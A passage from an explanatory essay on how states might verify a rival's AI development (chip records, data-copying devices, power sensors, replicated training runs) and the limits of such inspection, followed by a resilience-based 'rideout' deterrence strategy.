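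Satellite images help mainly with the first task, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. For the second task, they suggest security features in the chips to record what the chips have done, devices to copy the data passing between chips, and sensors to measure things like power use. Inspectors could compare these records with the owner's account of the work. If the owner claimed to have trained a certain model, inspectors could repeat parts of the training run to see whether they got the same result, and then test the model themselves.

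All of this depends on the owner's consent, and much of it also requires equipment that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and national intelligence would need less preparation, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. Even with full access, inspectors could test only for abilities they had thought of. They might miss that a model was very good at a kind of cryptanalysis their tests didn't cover, just as the critics of DES in 1976 did not know the attack its tables were meant to stop.

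Some analysts want to rely less on watching the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict over AI by becoming more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from reaching a breakthrough first. A government can repair weak computer systems and protect its own data centres without knowing how good its rival's best model is. But the government would still have to guess what kinds of attack to prepare for, and a secret advance could make that guess wrong.
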